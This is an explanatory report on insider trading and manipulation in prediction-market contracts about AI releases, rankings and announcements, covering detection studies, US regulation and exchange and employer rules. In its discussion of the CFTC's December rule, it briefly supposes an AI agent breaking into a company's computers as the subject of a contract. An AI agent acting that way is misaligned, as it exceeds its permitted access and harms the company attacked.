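In several studies, academics have searched all of Polymarket for informed trading, meaning trading by people who know more than the rest of the market, whether they are skilled forecasters or insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) compares the main approaches.

Mitts and Ofir (2026) scored pairs of one wallet and one market on five criteria. They flagged 210,718 pairs, with profits totaling $143 million, or only about $680 per pair on average. The flagged group differed from what chance would produce by 60 standard deviations, which practically rules out luck for the group but not for any particular pair.

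The study measured $143 million in suspicious profits but had no way to establish what the traders knew. NPR's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the sum as money earned by bettors with insider information. Joshua Mitts was more careful, telling NPR that the trader in its headline, who made $316,346 on five bets, "could have possessed the information without being an insider".

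Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) studied accounts instead and identified 1,950 of 1.72 million, or about one in 880, as possibly having traded on non-public information. One of their tools tests whether luck could plausibly explain an account's record. It recalculates the account's profit many times, each time reversing a random selection of its bets. If a trader makes ten equal bets at 50 cents and wins nine, random reversals would do at least that well only about 1% of the time, so the trader probably has some skill or information.

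This test can't find someone who bets once, because reversing a single even-money bet wins half the time. It could not have flagged the 13 new wallets if they had bet only on OpenAI's browser. The team therefore used a separate method for single events, based on an account's life cycle and how strongly it backed one outcome. The test also can't tell an insider from a good analyst. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) argues that persistent skill and insider trading are different questions, and that no statistical method can establish whether a trader had non-public information.

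Another method ignores who traded and measures how much of the price's eventual move took place before the news became public. If a contract starts at 10 cents, reaches 64 cents just before a launch and then pays $1, the price made 54 of its 90 cents of movement before the news, so the score is 60%. The score needs an adjustment for contracts with a deadline, because their prices should drift down as time runs out. A high score could mean that insiders were buying, but accurate press rumours would have the same effect. Fan and colleagues note that the score could be obtained for only a small share of markets.

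*ForesightFlow* (2026) combines this score with data on new wallets and with measures from stock-market research. One of these measures, Kyle's lambda, estimates how far the price moves for a given amount of net buying. It may be misleading for many AI contracts, because in a thin market a modest purchase by someone with no special knowledge can move the price a long way. The paper also provides a test set of eight publicly documented episodes, some of them corporate. Eight is very few for testing a method, particularly as most such episodes are only suspected cases.

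Missing data has also limited this work. For two markets on Iran, *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) covers only trades from around settlement, because the index it used lacked the earlier trades, which would have been the most revealing. This gap can be filled, since Fan and colleagues later collected 1.24 billion trades directly from the blockchain.

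The $143 million and the 1,950 accounts cover all of Polymarket, including sport, politics and cryptocurrency. Neither figure can be scaled down to AI contracts, because the share of traders with inside information may be very different there. It could be higher because thousands of employees may know a launch date, or lower because insiders can win less in most AI markets, where the sums are small.

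### How common is it, and does it make prices more accurate?

One dismissal and one set of charges give only a rough lower limit on the number of employees who have traded. The wallet counts don't give an upper limit. The 60 wallets that Unusual Whales flagged could belong to 60 people who worked at OpenAI, to five or to none. An employee who used an old account, bet small amounts or asked a relative to place the bet would probably escape notice. Searches of public blockchains also miss trades on Kalshi, whose records of individual customers are private.

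It is also unclear how much of the suspicious trading came from employees. Distinguishing an employee's bet from one based on a leak or a rumour requires knowing who owned the wallet, when that person learned the date and what the press had already reported. OpenAI could compare its access records with the times of the 77 flagged positions, but the wallets' owners would remain unknown unless Polymarket or the authorities could identify them.

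Insider bets may have made prices more accurate, but nobody has shown this for AI launches. For geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues found that no group of accounts made trades that helped predict whether an event would happen within days, after accounting for the current price. The price may already have reflected what the best-informed traders knew, or those traders may not have known the dates. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

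A similar test for AI would compare prices before and after each group of flagged bets. If a contract rose from 40 to 70 cents after such bets and the model then came out on time, the bets made the price more accurate. The test would also have to include equally large bets from new wallets on launches that never happened. Hardly anyone has looked for those bets, because they lost money.

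## What do the law and exchange rules require?

Under US law, an exchange may list only event contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and traders may not use confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Neither rule is specific to AI, and neither stops an AI developer's employees from betting as long as they don't misuse information or manipulate the outcome. Venues and employers have added stricter bans.

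### The exchange's duty

The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces, requires registered exchanges to meet core principles, including the manipulation standard. The standard applies to Kalshi and Polymarket US, but not to Polymarket's main site, which isn't registered.

The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that a law passed in 2000 lets an exchange certify that its own new contract complies with the rules and list it without CFTC review. The exchange can also choose to ask for approval first. A certification can reach the CFTC as late as one business day before trading starts, so people may already hold the contract if the CFTC objects later.

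Under the CFTC's general guidance on cash-settled contracts, an exchange should choose a settlement figure that is reliable, public and timely. If a private company produces the figure, the exchange should also check that the company limits the opportunity and incentive to manipulate it, for example by banning its employees from trading. For a contract on the top model on Arena's text board, the ranking is public and up to date. Checking Arena's safeguards against manipulation is harder, because before certifying the contract the exchange would need to know who can delay a listing, whether those people may bet, and how much the ranked companies pay Arena.

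The word "readily" matters because almost any outcome can be manipulated with enough money or effort. A contract on first place on the text board, which has five million votes, probably meets the standard if the exchange also limits how much each person can hold. A contract on a new model's first score is more doubtful because that score may rest on only 1,000 votes. Kalshi lists release-date contracts, although they are the hardest to defend because one manager can change the outcome by moving a launch.

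### When is it illegal to trade on inside information?

The main rule for traders is the CFTC's Rule 180.1 (2011), which bans fraud and manipulation. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that this includes the misuse of secrets by someone who already owes their source a "duty of trust or confidence". The CFTC modelled the rule on Rule 10b-5, the main insider-trading rule for shares, but commodity law has always let businesses trade on what they know about their own affairs. For example, a farmer who expects a poor harvest can trade wheat futures without telling anyone.

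The clearest case is an engineer at OpenAI who knows that a model will launch on Thursday and buys Yes contracts at 40 cents. The engineer owes OpenAI a duty to keep the date secret and not to profit from it, so by betting, the engineer deceives OpenAI and breaks the rule, even though it is the traders on the other side who lose the money. If the engineer tips off a friend who knows that the tip is a breach, both can be liable.

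OpenAI would be in a different position if it placed the same bet itself, because it can't deceive itself about its own information. It would still be manipulating the market if it then rescheduled the launch to win the bet.

A contractor without a confidentiality agreement is a harder case. Suppose a freelance designer makes the graphics for the launch and bets on the date. A duty can exist without a signed agreement if the two sides have a relationship of trust or a history of keeping such things secret. Prosecutors would have a good argument if OpenAI marked the files "confidential until Thursday" and the designer had kept quiet about three earlier launches, but a weak one if OpenAI had never worked with the designer before and sent the files without any instructions.

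An outsider who finds a new model's name in a public code repository may bet on it. The information is public, even if nobody else has noticed it, and the outsider owes nobody a duty. The bet would not be allowed if the outsider had used a stolen password to find the name in a private repository.

Rule 180.1 applies to any swap, including one traded on an unregistered site such as Polymarket's main site, so the CFTC can bring cases over bets there. The legal definition of a swap covers a contract that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". In the Google case, the defence argues that bets on search rankings don't qualify. A contract on the release of GPT-6 fits the definition more easily than one on the year's most-searched singer, because a release plainly affects OpenAI's sales. So a ruling for the defence wouldn't necessarily protect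 someone who bets on model launches.

### The CFTC's moves in 2026

In 2024 the CFTC proposed a blanket ban on contracts about gaming, war and a few other activities. It withdrew the proposal on 4 February 2026, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors.

On 25 February, the CFTC's enforcement division issued an advisory saying that it has full authority over illegal trading on any registered exchange, including prediction markets. The advisory came after Kalshi had closed two insider trading cases, as Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) notes. One was against an editor for MrBeast and the other against a political candidate who had bet on his own race. Like a manager who can change a launch date, the candidate could influence the outcome as well as know about it.

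In March the CFTC issued guidance on contracts readily susceptible to manipulation and asked for comments by 30 April on possible new rules (Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*). The trading-firm association PTG argued for contracts designed to resist manipulation and settled on objective data, and repeated the argument in a later letter (PTG, 2026). It also called fair access to information about the event a precondition for a good market, a standard that would be hard to meet for a contract on a secret release date.

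The March request covered the core principles for exchanges, but the proposal that followed on 10 June dealt only with when a contract on certain listed activities is contrary to the public interest (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations*, 2026). Later rules may take up the core principles and blockchain markets (KPMG, *Prediction Markets*).

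In September, the CFTC warned exchanges that bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry heightened manipulation risks, which exchanges must address before listing them (Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). A contract that pays if OpenAI announces AGI carries much the same risk, because an executive could decide the outcome with one sentence.

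In October the CFTC proposed rules stating that it, not the states, has authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture (Law360, *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*). A reporting rule finalised in November will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). On 3 December the CFTC proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards to fund accounts.

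The next day it approved the final version of the June proposal. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication, so it won't apply before February 2027.

### Does the December rule cover AI contracts?

The rule lets the CFTC ban a contract that involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, but only after a review of the public interest. According to Gayed, the final rule keeps the proposal's narrow meaning of "involve," under which a contract involves an activity only if something that happens within that activity determines how the contract settles.

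The CFTC illustrated this test in June with the Strait of Hormuz. A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict there involves war. A contract on how much oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would change the amount. Applying the reasoning in the June proposal to AI gives these results:

| Contract | Listed activity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is first on Arena | Probably none | Voters compare products |
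| When a developer releases a model | None | It is a business decision |
| Whether a company announces AGI | None | A lawful statement decides it |
| Which AI wins a chess tournament staged for an audience | Probably gaming | Skill in a game decides it |
| Whether an AI agent breaks into a company's computers | Probably unlawful activity | The break-in decides it |
| Whether a court holds a developer liable for a break-in | None | A lawful judgment decides it |

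A leaderboard seems to fall outside the proposed definition of gaming, although it has rules, scores and a chess rating scale. Under that definition, people must typically take part for recreation or to entertain others, and the outcome must depend on their luck, skill or athletic ability during the activity. Developers, however, enter models to attract customers. The CFTC also treats the Nobel Prize and the Academy Awards as contests rather than games because judges outside the activity choose the winners, and Arena's voters have a similar role.

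ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify because its puzzles are games in the ordinary sense and a system scores by playing them well. But it should fall outside the definition because its purpose is to measure ability. The CFTC also suggested an alternative definition, under which the participants' goals must exist only within the game, like a quarterback's goal of completing a pass. ARC-AGI-3 should fall outside that definition too, because developers want more capable models with or without the benchmark.

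Contracts on AI accidents are the hardest to classify. In the CFTC's view, a contract on whether Bernard Madoff is convicted of fraud doesn't involve unlawful activity, because a court's judgment settles it. Settling a break-in contract on a published finding from METR might not have the same effect. The CFTC would treat a contract as involving terrorism if it paid out when a cyberattack, attributed by a federal agency to a state-sponsored or political group, shut down New York's electricity for a day. That contract also depends on the agency's finding, but the rule still covers it.

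A finding by METR may therefore count only as evidence of the break-in that decides the contract. A court ruling is safer but could take years. There is also some doubt whether a break-in by an AI agent is unlawful activity, because computer-crime laws generally require that a person acted intentionally. An exchange that wants a definite answer can submit the contract for approval before listing it. It can also ask staff to look at a draft, but they may decline, and their views aren't binding.

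Careless wording can bring an ordinary contract under the rule. In June the CFTC said that a contract on whether Nicolás Maduro leaves office would involve assassination unless its terms limited which kinds of departure count. Read literally, that statement also covers a contract on whether Sam Altman stops being OpenAI's chief executive. The exchange can avoid the problem by counting only resignation, dismissal or natural death.

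Nearly all AI contracts traded today are on rankings, releases, scores and announcements, so the CFTC probably can't use the December rule to remove them. The exchange's duty on manipulation and Rule 180.1 still apply to them.

### The tests for settlement and inside information

The June proposal contains the CFTC's most detailed account of what makes an event contract risky. Its tests formally apply only to the listed activities, but they are useful for checking an AI contract.

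The CFTC would consider whether a contract's settlement criteria are "clear, objective, and publicly verifiable", and whether the contract identifies the triggering event and how to establish that it happened. Ambiguous, overly complex or misleading terms would count against a contract. Polymarket's rule for the first score of xAI's next model would do well because it specifies when to check the score and what happens if the score is late or never appears. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms would do worse because they don't name a leaderboard category. A contract that counted any product "recognized as a successor to GPT-5" would fail the objectivity requirement.

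An AGI contract would more easily pass the same test if it settled on a company's announcement rather than a panel's vote, even where the panel version would give a more useful forecast. An exchange could improve the panel version's chances by publishing the definition of AGI and requiring the panel to give written reasons.

The CFTC would also consider whether the exchange's dispute process suits the disputes a contract is likely to cause. Because the standard is suitability rather than independence, a committee of the exchange's own board could meet it, although traders would have good reason to want someone else to decide disputes.

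The CFTC's greatest concern about inside information is with contracts where only a few people have real insight and the law or a duty of confidentiality stops them from trading. Everyone else is guessing, so the price carries little information. The CFTC gives the examples of a referee's calls in a particular game and the location of a military attack.

Contracts on release dates have some of this problem, because the people who know the dates are bound to secrecy. But outsiders can estimate the dates from public tests, press reports and the gaps between earlier releases. The problem is worse for the contracts on the debut score of a Claude Mythos model if Anthropic had seen the score privately, as Arena's policy allows.

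The CFTC counts safeguards in a contract's favour, including bans on groups of traders who are likely to have inside information, surveillance of trading, and checks on customers' identities. It also considers the risk that banning a contract would push trading offshore as a reason to allow it. No single factor decides the matter, so a contract could pass review even if many insiders were tempted to trade it.

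In the proposal's discussion of sport, the CFTC is less worried about a game's final score than about an outcome that one person controls, because many players contribute to the score and attempts to distort it leave visible signs. By that reasoning, a contract on Arena's ranking, which combines thousands of votes, is safer than one on a release date. It is only partly safe, because a few people at Arena decide when to add a model.

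### Whom the venues ban

Kalshi bars three groups from trading in a market: employees of the source agency, people who hold material non-public information, and people who can influence the outcome. Kalshi names the developer as the source for release-date contracts, so the first ban stops every OpenAI employee from betting on an OpenAI release, whatever their job. On a leaderboard contract, the first ban covers only the leaderboard's staff, so an OpenAI engineer may bet on who comes first unless one of the other two bans applies.

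The second ban is wider than Rule 180.1 because it depends on what a trader knows, not on whether they owe anyone a duty, so it covers the freelance designer who never signed anything. The third ban would cover a manager who sets a launch date, but it needs a limit. Anyone can influence Arena's ranking by voting, so a literal reading would bar every visitor. Barring only people with "a substantial ability to determine the outcome" would be more workable.

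In March 2026, Polymarket published rules for both its main site and its US venue. They ban trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and trading by people in a position to influence the outcome. Like the law, the first two bans focus on a breach of duty, so they are narrower than Kalshi's. The table compares the rules for a contract on the date of an OpenAI release.

| Trader | Rule 180.1 | Kalshi | Polymarket |
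|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who knows the date | Illegal | Banned | Banned |
| Employee who doesn't know the date and can't affect it | Legal | Banned | Allowed |
| Contractor who knows the date but has no confidentiality agreement | Depends on the relationship | Banned | Depends on the relationship |
| Outsider who read a public repository | Legal | Allowed | Allowed |

Polymarket's two venues share these bans, but only Polymarket US has a legal duty to monitor trading and enforce its rules, because it is a registered exchange. The main site has promised its users similar rules.

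### Employers' policies and Anthropic's listing

OpenAI's policy forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including on prediction markets, and the company has dismissed someone for it. Google put its engineer on leave after the charges. To enforce a policy against misusing information, an employer has to establish what the employee knew when they placed the bet.

Some firms go further and ban employees from any bet on the company. The employer then only has to show that the employee made the trade. But such a ban can miss contracts that don't name the company. In a close contest between Google and OpenAI, an OpenAI employee who buys No on Google is in effect betting on OpenAI. A complete policy would cover every contract that the company's own actions could decide.

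Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, in an offering that the Associated Press called the largest on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Rule 10b-5 already covered private sales of its shares, but now anyone with a brokerage account can trade them, so an employee who knows about an unannounced model has a much larger market in which to misuse that knowledge.

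Securities law won't cover every bet on Anthropic. Information is material to the shares only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Delaying a minor release from Friday to Monday would hardly affect a company worth about $1.75 trillion, but it could cut the price of a Polymarket contract from 90 cents to zero. An employee could honestly conclude that the delay was immaterial to the shares and still break commodities law by betting on it.

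Public companies must also state each year whether they have an insider-trading policy, and file a copy if they do. Anthropic's first annual report should therefore make its policy on share trading public. The requirement covers trading in a company's own securities, so the policy need not mention event contracts.

The listing could also affect which agency regulates a contract. The CFTC's exclusive authority doesn't extend to security-based swaps, which the Securities and Exchange Commission regulates. These include contracts on the price of a single company's shares and on some events that directly affect the company's finances. A contract on Anthropic's share price could easily be a security-based swap, while one on whether Claude leads Arena almost certainly would not be.

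### Congress, the EU and the UK

Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 deal with trading by public officials. Representative Ritchie Torres's Public Integrity in Financial Prediction Markets Act would stop federal officials from trading contracts on government action when they have, or could get, inside information. Senators Jeff Merkley and Amy Klobuchar proposed a broader ban on event-contract trading by the president, members of Congress and other senior officials. Neither bill is aimed at the staff of private companies. Bills that don't pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

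Existing law bars federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade swaps for personal gain. That ban should apply to a government tester who learns a model's launch date while evaluating it.

In the EU, the rules for an event contract depend on whether the authorities see it as a financial product or a bet. In 2018, the EU's securities regulator temporarily banned the sale to retail customers of binary options, which, like event contracts, pay a fixed sum or nothing. National regulators followed with their own bans. EU rules on insider dealing apply to financial instruments, so they may not reach a contract that a country treats as gambling. Gambling authorities in several countries, including France and Belgium, have restricted access to Polymarket.

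The UK banned the sale of binary options to retail customers in 2019 and generally treats bets on non-financial events as gambling. The Gambling Act 2005 makes cheating at gambling a crime. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people, including former Conservative politicians and party staff, over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. Prosecutors allege that some people bet on a date they had learned in confidence. An AI developer's employee who bet on an unannounced launch would also be using confidential information.

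## Should employees of AI developers be allowed to trade?

Employees of AI developers probably shouldn't be allowed to trade on their own employer's releases and scores, where they may know the answer or be able to change it. The case for letting them trade is much stronger on broad questions about where the technology is heading, where they have better judgement than most traders but can't be sure of the result. US law doesn't settle the matter, since it mainly bans the misuse of secrets and the manipulation of outcomes.

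### The case for letting them trade

Prediction markets are useful for their forecasts, which improve when people who know more trade. Suppose a contract on whether a model will be released by Friday costs 40 cents. An engineer who knows that the launch is set for Thursday buys until the price reaches 90 cents. Anyone who looks at the price now gets a much better forecast for free.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years. In *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (Roytburg, 2026), he said of insiders, "You want them trading." He also estimated that half of the move in a company's share price around a major announcement comes before the news, and that insiders cause half of that early move. If the same were true of a contract that rises from 40 cents to $1, insiders would account for 15 of the 60 cents.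 This is a rough guess from an interview, but it gives an idea of how much early price movement a fully effective ban might prevent.

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to say much the same. In a 2025 interview with CBS, quoted in *Prediction markets have an inescapable insider trading problem*, Coplan called it "a good thing" for people to have an edge in the market. The message had changed by May 2026. Benzinga's *Polymarket Founder Says Insider Trading Fears Are 'Outlandish And Baseless'* (2026) reports that Coplan, speaking to a Harvard audience, dismissed worries about insider trading and fixed games. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because insiders can't improve prices unless they trade. Coplan's company also earns money from trading, regardless of who trades.

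The best argument for allowing employees of AI developers to trade is that developers can know what their models can do months before the public does. Suppose an OpenAI researcher sees an unreleased model score 95% on a test where the best public score is 60%. A contract on whether any model will pass 90% this year costs 20 cents, and the researcher's purchases raise the price to 70 cents. Software companies, hospitals and governments that see the new price have months to prepare for a more capable system, whereas under a trading ban they would have to wait until OpenAI chose to tell them.

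Each informed trader matters more when few people trade. In a market with a few dozen participants, an employee may be the only person who can correct a wrong price. Hanson (2007) points out in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that a market needs only enough volume to attract a few people with relevant information. Without them, a wrong price can last. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that trades researchers placed at random on Manifold still affected prices weeks later, most of all in markets with few traders.

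But most of the accuracy of existing markets doesn't seem to come from insiders. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, draw on a study of Polymarket by Gómez-Cram and colleagues. It credits the accuracy of prices to about 3% of accounts, which trade on public information in 78 different markets on average. The suspected insiders were 967 accounts with 0.2% of trading volume, and they appeared in only 6% of markets. (Another account of the team's work gives 1,950 accounts.)

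The same team found that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of company earnings outcomes one day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, according to City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* So markets on company news can be accurate even though suspected insiders do very little of the trading overall. AI contracts are more thinly traded than most, so insiders could matter more, but nobody has measured whether they do.

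### What insiders cost everyone else

The standard model of adverse selection, from 1985, is named after the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom. In its simplest form, a contract pays $1 or nothing, and both outcomes are equally likely at first. A share *m* of traders know the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. A market maker quotes a price to sell at (the ask) and a price to buy at (the bid) without knowing who will trade next.

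Competition keeps the market maker's expected profit at zero. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) explains that rivals would undercut a market maker that charged more, and traders would exploit one that charged less. The ask price must therefore equal the probability of Yes given that someone has just decided to buy.

If the answer is Yes, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others. The chance that the next trader buys is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2, or (1 + *m*)/2. If the answer is No, only half of the uninformed traders buy, so the chance is (1 − *m*)/2. The two chances add up to one and the outcomes are equally likely, which gives

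ask = P(Yes | buy) = (1 + *m*)/2, bid = (1 − *m*)/2, spread = *m*.

| Share who know the answer | Bid | Ask | Spread | Insider's gain per contract | Outsider's average loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 45¢ | 55¢ | 10¢ | 45¢ | 5¢ |
| 40% | 30¢ | 70¢ | 40¢ | 30¢ | 20¢ |

With 100 traders and *m* at 10%, ten insiders gain 45 cents each and 90 outsiders lose 5 cents each. Both totals come to $4.50, so the outsiders pay for all the insiders' profit. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same straight-line relationship between the spread and the share of informed traders from more general assumptions.

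The model also partly supports Hanson. If the answer is Yes and 10% of traders are informed, the price takes about 110 trades on average to climb from 50% to at least 90%. With 40% informed, it takes seven or eight, because each purchase is much stronger evidence.

That result assumes that outsiders keep trading however much they lose. Suppose instead that 1,000 outsiders enjoy trading enough to accept some loss, with limits distributed evenly from zero to 10 cents per contract, and that everyone trades equally often. If 50 insiders join, about 365 outsiders leave and the spread settles at about 7 cents. If 60 insiders join, each departure raises the insiders' share, which widens the spread and drives out more outsiders until none remain. The insiders then stop trading too, because they have nobody to profit from.

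Accuracy can start to fall well before that. An analyst who has studied a developer's past launches might put the chance of a release at 60%. If the ask is 55 cents, the analyst buys and expects to make 5 cents. If it is 70 cents, the analyst does nothing, and the price never reflects the research. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* argues that informed trading is less profitable without wide participation by people who trade for other reasons, so traders collect less information. On Polymarket, the crowd supplies about 70% of the volume, and its losses pay the skilled 3%. Insiders compete with analysts for that money.

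This problem is worse for release dates because a firm launch date may exist only in the last few weeks, whereas a good analyst can estimate one six months ahead. Letting insiders trade could therefore make the price more accurate in the final week but less accurate in the months before, when customers and governments have more use for a forecast.

Hanson compares trading to poker and advises outsiders to leave if they can't spot the fool at the table. This is sensible for any one person, but the market would be empty if every outsider did it. Hanson takes the problem more seriously in his 2007 paper, where he suggests that well-informed traders should announce their trades in advance and mentions that someone who wants the forecast could subsidise trading. Macey and Enriques reply that a recreational bettor who gives up loses only some entertainment, and that venues have their own reasons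 to keep customers. They are right about the bettor, but the spreads that drive bettors away also put off the analysts who make the forecast useful.

### When the trader can change the outcome

Suppose an employee buys 20,000 No contracts at 30 cents each on a release by 31 December. The position costs $6,000 and pays $20,000 if the release misses the deadline, a gain of $14,000. At the market's odds, the expected profit is zero, because a 30% chance of gaining $14,000 offsets a 70% chance of losing $6,000. But if the employee can raise the chance of a delay to 50%, by reporting a bug late or asking for one more test, the expected profit rises to $4,000, while the delay might cost the developer millions.

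A bet on Yes can be more dangerous. Suppose a safety tester has bought 20,000 Yes contracts at 70 cents and finds a serious problem on 29 December. The tester makes $6,000 by keeping quiet but loses $14,000 if reporting the problem delays the launch. Many employees already have a stake in launches because they own shares, but those shares lose value if a dangerous release ends badly. The contract pays in full on 31 December whatever happens in January.

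*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) analyses how employees trading in a company's internal market can manipulate the outcomes they bet on. In the model, employees disagree about whether a project will meet its deadline, and each can spend effort to make success more or less likely. They work towards the outcome they bet on, so some of their effort cancels out and is wasted.

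The rest affects the project. If two traders are equally cautious, their combined effort makes success more likely when the price is below 50 cents and less likely when it is above, because effort multiplies the odds. Multiplying the odds by 1.22 raises a 50% chance to 55%, but a 90% chance to less than 92%. The trader whose own estimate is closer to 50% therefore gains more from effort. When the price is 80 cents, that trader is the pessimist, so opening a market on a launch that looks likely would make the launch slightly less likely.

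In the model, helping and hindering are equally easy. At an AI developer, one person can delay a launch but can't finish an AI model alone, so the push towards delay is probably stronger than in the model. Ottaviani and Sørensen had no data on the size of the effect. They also found that the market still gives managers useful information, a benefit to weigh against the harm from manipulation.

*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) showed that a company can reward good forecasts without rewarding sabotage, but with *n* forecasters this can cost roughly *n* times as much in the worst case. If 200 employees took part in a scheme that would normally cost $1,000, the safe version might cost about $200,000. A public exchange can't offer this protection because every Yes contract has a matching No contract, so someone profits whichever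 way the market resolves.

Manipulation also costs other traders money. Dai and colleagues modelled contracts that settle on the price of a traded asset, and found that ordinary traders lose more than the manipulator gains, even if they never trade with the manipulator. Part of their loss covers the cost of moving the price. An employee who delayed a launch to profit from a bet on No would similarly take money from Yes holders, and the delay would also harm the company and its customers.

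Macey and Enriques defend informed trading in general, but they would normally keep "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcome a participant can materially influence, off exchanges. They compare these contracts to life insurance on a stranger, which the law does not recognise because it gives the holder an interest in the stranger's death. In one of their examples, the chief executive of a large cryptocurrency exchange used an earnings call to read out all the words that people had bet on. A participant could likewise influence the outcome of a contract on an AGI announcement.

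Market prices become less useful once people suspect manipulation, even if there is none. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led to worse decisions. If developers' staff could freely bet on their own launches, a customer who saw a low market price for an on-time launch might reasonably wonder whether somebody was arranging a delay.

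### How a price gives away a secret

If OpenAI's employees can trade on its release dates, the market price can reveal its plans to competitors. If a contract on a release this week rises from 15 cents to 80 in one morning without any published news, Google's managers can infer that a launch is close and bring forward their own, even without knowing who bought. A flat price can be just as revealing. If everyone knows that OpenAI's staff trade freely, a contract that stays at 5 cents suggests that no release is coming that week.

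Traders who copy an insider's bets spread the inside information further. Gizmodo reports that followers of a tracking account traded on its post about the suspicious bets on OpenAI's browser. According to *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, one bot that copies suspected insiders reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 around Maduro's capture. Even an employee's $500 bet could reveal confidential information if a bot copies it and increases the total amount wagered.

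*Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes this kind of leakage from armed forces. AI developers also have secrets with security consequences. A market might offer a contract on whether a developer will disclose the theft of a model by the end of the month. If the price jumps from 3 to 40 cents, the thieves learn that the company has noticed them.

Hanson takes a moderate position on protecting such secrets. He thinks organisations may bind their own staff by contract, but the law shouldn't oblige everybody else to help keep their secrets. Macey and Enriques add that a firm has less reason to produce valuable information if its staff can use up the information's value by trading on it. They consider this a minor problem for prediction markets, except for contracts on particular corporate events. That exception covers every contract on a release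 date.

### Could trading warn the public about AI risk?

Companies can also keep secrets that the public needs to know. An employee who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous may be afraid to say so. By buying contracts on an AI accident, the employee could anonymously raise the price and give the public a warning backed by the employee's own money.

However, a price doesn't show the reasons behind it. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026). The public learned this from reporters, and Polymarket then shared the story on its social media account. If the same employees had bet against the models' release, the price would have fallen, just as it would have over a bug or a shortage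 of chips.

The price may not even move much. The suspicious bets on Maduro's removal put $38,533 at risk at an average price of 7.4 cents and made about $485,000. According to Macey and Enriques' account of research by Mitts and Ofir, the bets had no noticeable effect on the price. The same sum would move the price in a very thin AI market, but so would a random trade, as the Manifold experiment showed, and readers couldn't tell which kind of trade had moved it.

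Employees who can trade also have a reason to keep quiet about what they know. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a serious AI accident happens starts at 5 cents, and an employee buys 2,000 a day for ten days at an average of 10 cents. If the accident happens, the employee makes $18,000. Speaking up on the first day would push up the price and eliminate most of that profit, so the employee earns more by staying silent and disguising the orders until the buying is finished.

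After that, an employee who holds the contracts gains only if the accident happens. If the developer takes the price as a warning, investigates and fixes the model, the 20,000 contracts expire worthless and the employee loses $2,000.

A better version is to buy first, publish the evidence and then sell. If the price rises to 60 cents, the employee makes $10,000 even if the accident never happens. Some short sellers work this way in the stock market, betting against a company and then publishing what they have found. This rewards disclosure, though only after a delay, and it also rewards exaggeration. In June 2026, US prosecutors announced the conviction of the well-known short seller Andrew Left for manipulating share prices through media campaigns. The warning in this version also comes from the published evidence, and the trade only pays the employee for providing it.

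Whistleblowing is a better way than trading for employees to disclose dangers, because a report can include test results and its recipient can ask questions. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, protects employees who assess critical safety risks at large developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people in the company. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. US financial regulators also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases. But those awards are for reporting breaches of financial law, so an employee who reports a dangerous model may not qualify.

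These channels have gaps, because managers can ignore an internal report and SB 53 doesn't protect everyone who might learn of a danger. Journalists can fill some of these gaps, since they can check evidence, protect a source and explain the risk. Hanson argues that any law against trading by government employees should, by the same logic, stop them from talking to reporters. The two are alike for an employer that wants to keep a secret, but they differ for everyone else because a reporter's source doesn't usually profit from delaying disclosure or take money from people who don't have the information.

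### Which arguments apply to which information?

An OpenAI employee might bet on OpenAI's next launch, on Google's, or on whether any model will pass a difficult test by 2028. The arguments about employee trading apply differently to each of these bets.

| | Own employer's plans | A rival's plans | General technical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the forecast? | Yes, often only near the end | Sometimes | Yes, and early |
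| Drives out other traders? | Strongly | Strongly if it comes from a leak | Weakly |
| Can the trader change the outcome? | Often | Rarely, except in rankings | Rarely |
| Reveals a secret? | Yes | Only if it comes from a leak | Rarely |

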